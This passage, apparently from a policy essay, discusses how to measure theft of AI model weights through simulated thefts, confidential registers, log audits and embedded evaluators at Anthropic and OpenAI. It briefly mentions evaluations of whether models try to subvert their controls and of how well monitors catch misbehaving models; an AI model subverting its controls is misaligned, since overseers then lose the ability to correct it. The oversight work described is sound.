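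A developer would need to run many simulated thefts to reliably compare how often it detects insiders and hackers. If the true detection rates were 50% for one route and 25% for the other, it would need about 58 tests of each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A realistic test can last months, so no company is likely to run 116 of them. Several developers could pool their results, but only if they ran similar tests. Even then, hired testers may be easier to catch than a state's best hackers, and the tests wouldn't measure whether a company would disclose a real theft.

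Companies would also need to report the same facts about each case: who employed the person involved, what access they had, how the thief first got in and whether any files left the company's systems. They wouldn't have to agree on whether a cloud technician counts as an insider, because an analyst could use those facts to apply any definition to every company's cases and count thefts that involved both insiders and hackers separately.

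Developers will be reluctant to publish such facts one by one, but they might give them to a trusted body that released only totals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a partial precedent. Participating companies gave METR non-public information about their most capable internal models and how they monitored their use of AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a joint report after the companies approved what it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically.

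A register of thefts would need a stricter rule, because a company that can approve each disclosure can also keep its own theft out of the total. The companies could agree in advance that the body keeping the register will publish the number of thefts by each route, whatever the result. Because there are so few developers, the body might have to combine several years of figures to avoid identifying a victim.

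The body holding the register would itself be an attractive target, because its files would describe how thieves had beaten each company's defences. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes one way to limit this risk. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the most restricted end only the researchers directly involved can see details of an unreleased model, which they discuss under a code name. METR has also disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

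Audits of old records could find thefts that companies missed at the time. Auditors could choose periods at random and search the logs for signs of hackers and dishonest staff that investigators have since learned to recognize. Suppose they searched a random tenth of the industry's records and found two previously unknown thefts. If tests with planted evidence showed that they caught half of all thefts, the estimated total would be 2 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 40. With only two cases, the 95% range would be about 5 to 144. Companies that delete their logs after 90 days could not be audited this way.

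Counts of attempts might be the most useful data, because successful thefts of weights may be too rare to compare. Even if companies detected and disclosed 90% of thefts by each route, and none were on record, there could still have been up to about three thefts by each. Attempts are more common, and a company can count blocked intrusions that reached the network around its weights and employees' reports of approaches by suspicious recruiters.

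Counts of recruitment approaches and hacking attempts would also be unreliable. An engineer who accepts a bribe won't report the offer. A company could estimate how many approaches go unreported by sending staff fake ones. If employees reported 60% of the fakes and 30 real approaches, the true total might be about 50 real approaches. But some employees would understandably resent the test, and people who ignore a fake recruiter may behave differently when the money is real. Hacking attempts are also hard to count because a single campaign can set off thousands of alarms.

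### What embedded evaluators and auditors could supply

Outsiders started working inside the two companies in late 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained that it wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The same reason would apply equally well to thefts.

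OpenAI followed a month later with narrower arrangements. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes work by four outside organisations on the alignment of OpenAI's models (whether they do what their developers intend), the models' safeguards and the company's monitoring systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms for two of the four organisations.

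| Evaluator | Agreed subject | Access | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their controls | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions; restrictions on using what employees say |
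| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI tests its models' alignment | Six weeks; OpenAI decides on requests for more access | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

METR's researchers at Anthropic are in the most promising position to count thefts. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). They can publish assessments of incidents, and Anthropic can't veto them. If Anthropic had discovered a theft without disclosing it, these researchers might hear of it.

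Anthropic may still redact material covered by attorney-client privilege, which could include the findings of a breach investigation, because companies often have their lawyers direct investigations of serious breaches. METR may say publicly that Anthropic removed something and whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the content. Readers might therefore learn that an incident had occurred but not how the thief got in.

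A study of a different subject shows how much a developer can redact. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the full report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

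That trade-off may be easier to accept for thefts than for research. A statement such as "two hacks, one insider theft and no mixed cases" would not speed up a competitor. METR could publish the three numbers and keep the evidence private. Readers would have to trust METR's count, but they would know more than they do now.

OpenAI's terms are less suitable. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would also be awkward for a study of theft, because an unreleased model may be the one a rival most wants.

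One of Apollo's terms could bias a count of thefts if evaluators studying theft worked under it. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A hack often leaves files and network records that an evaluator can check, while suspicion of an insider may begin with a colleague's remark, so hacks could be easier to report than suspected insiders. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which would at least warn readers that information is missing.

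Some of the work OpenAI's evaluators do is close to what a study of visibility would need, although none of them has agreed to look for stolen weights. METR has already tested how well OpenAI's monitors catch misbehaving models, and the two organisations have tentatively agreed on another test. Testers could use similar methods to play a dishonest engineer or a hacker with a stolen password. OpenAI would have to widen the scope of the tests, and the evaluators would need people who know network security and counterintelligence as well as AI.

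The outside auditors are harder to judge because their work has barely been defined. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with the White House in early December to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The companies also promised minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by the same date. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing any work.

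An auditor could satisfy these terms just by checking that a company has written a policy on protecting its weights. To help compare insider theft with hacking, the auditors would have to ask all six companies the same questions about thefts and attempts, search old logs in the same way, and report cases a company would rather keep quiet. The six companies include several of the most likely targets, so answers from all of them would be far more useful than a thorough study of one.

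Money could also affect what the auditors and evaluators find, because a firm that depends on a developer for future contracts has less reason to look hard for a theft that would embarrass it. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, which will also evaluate Anthropic's models, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic says embedded evaluators can report incidents, but acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.
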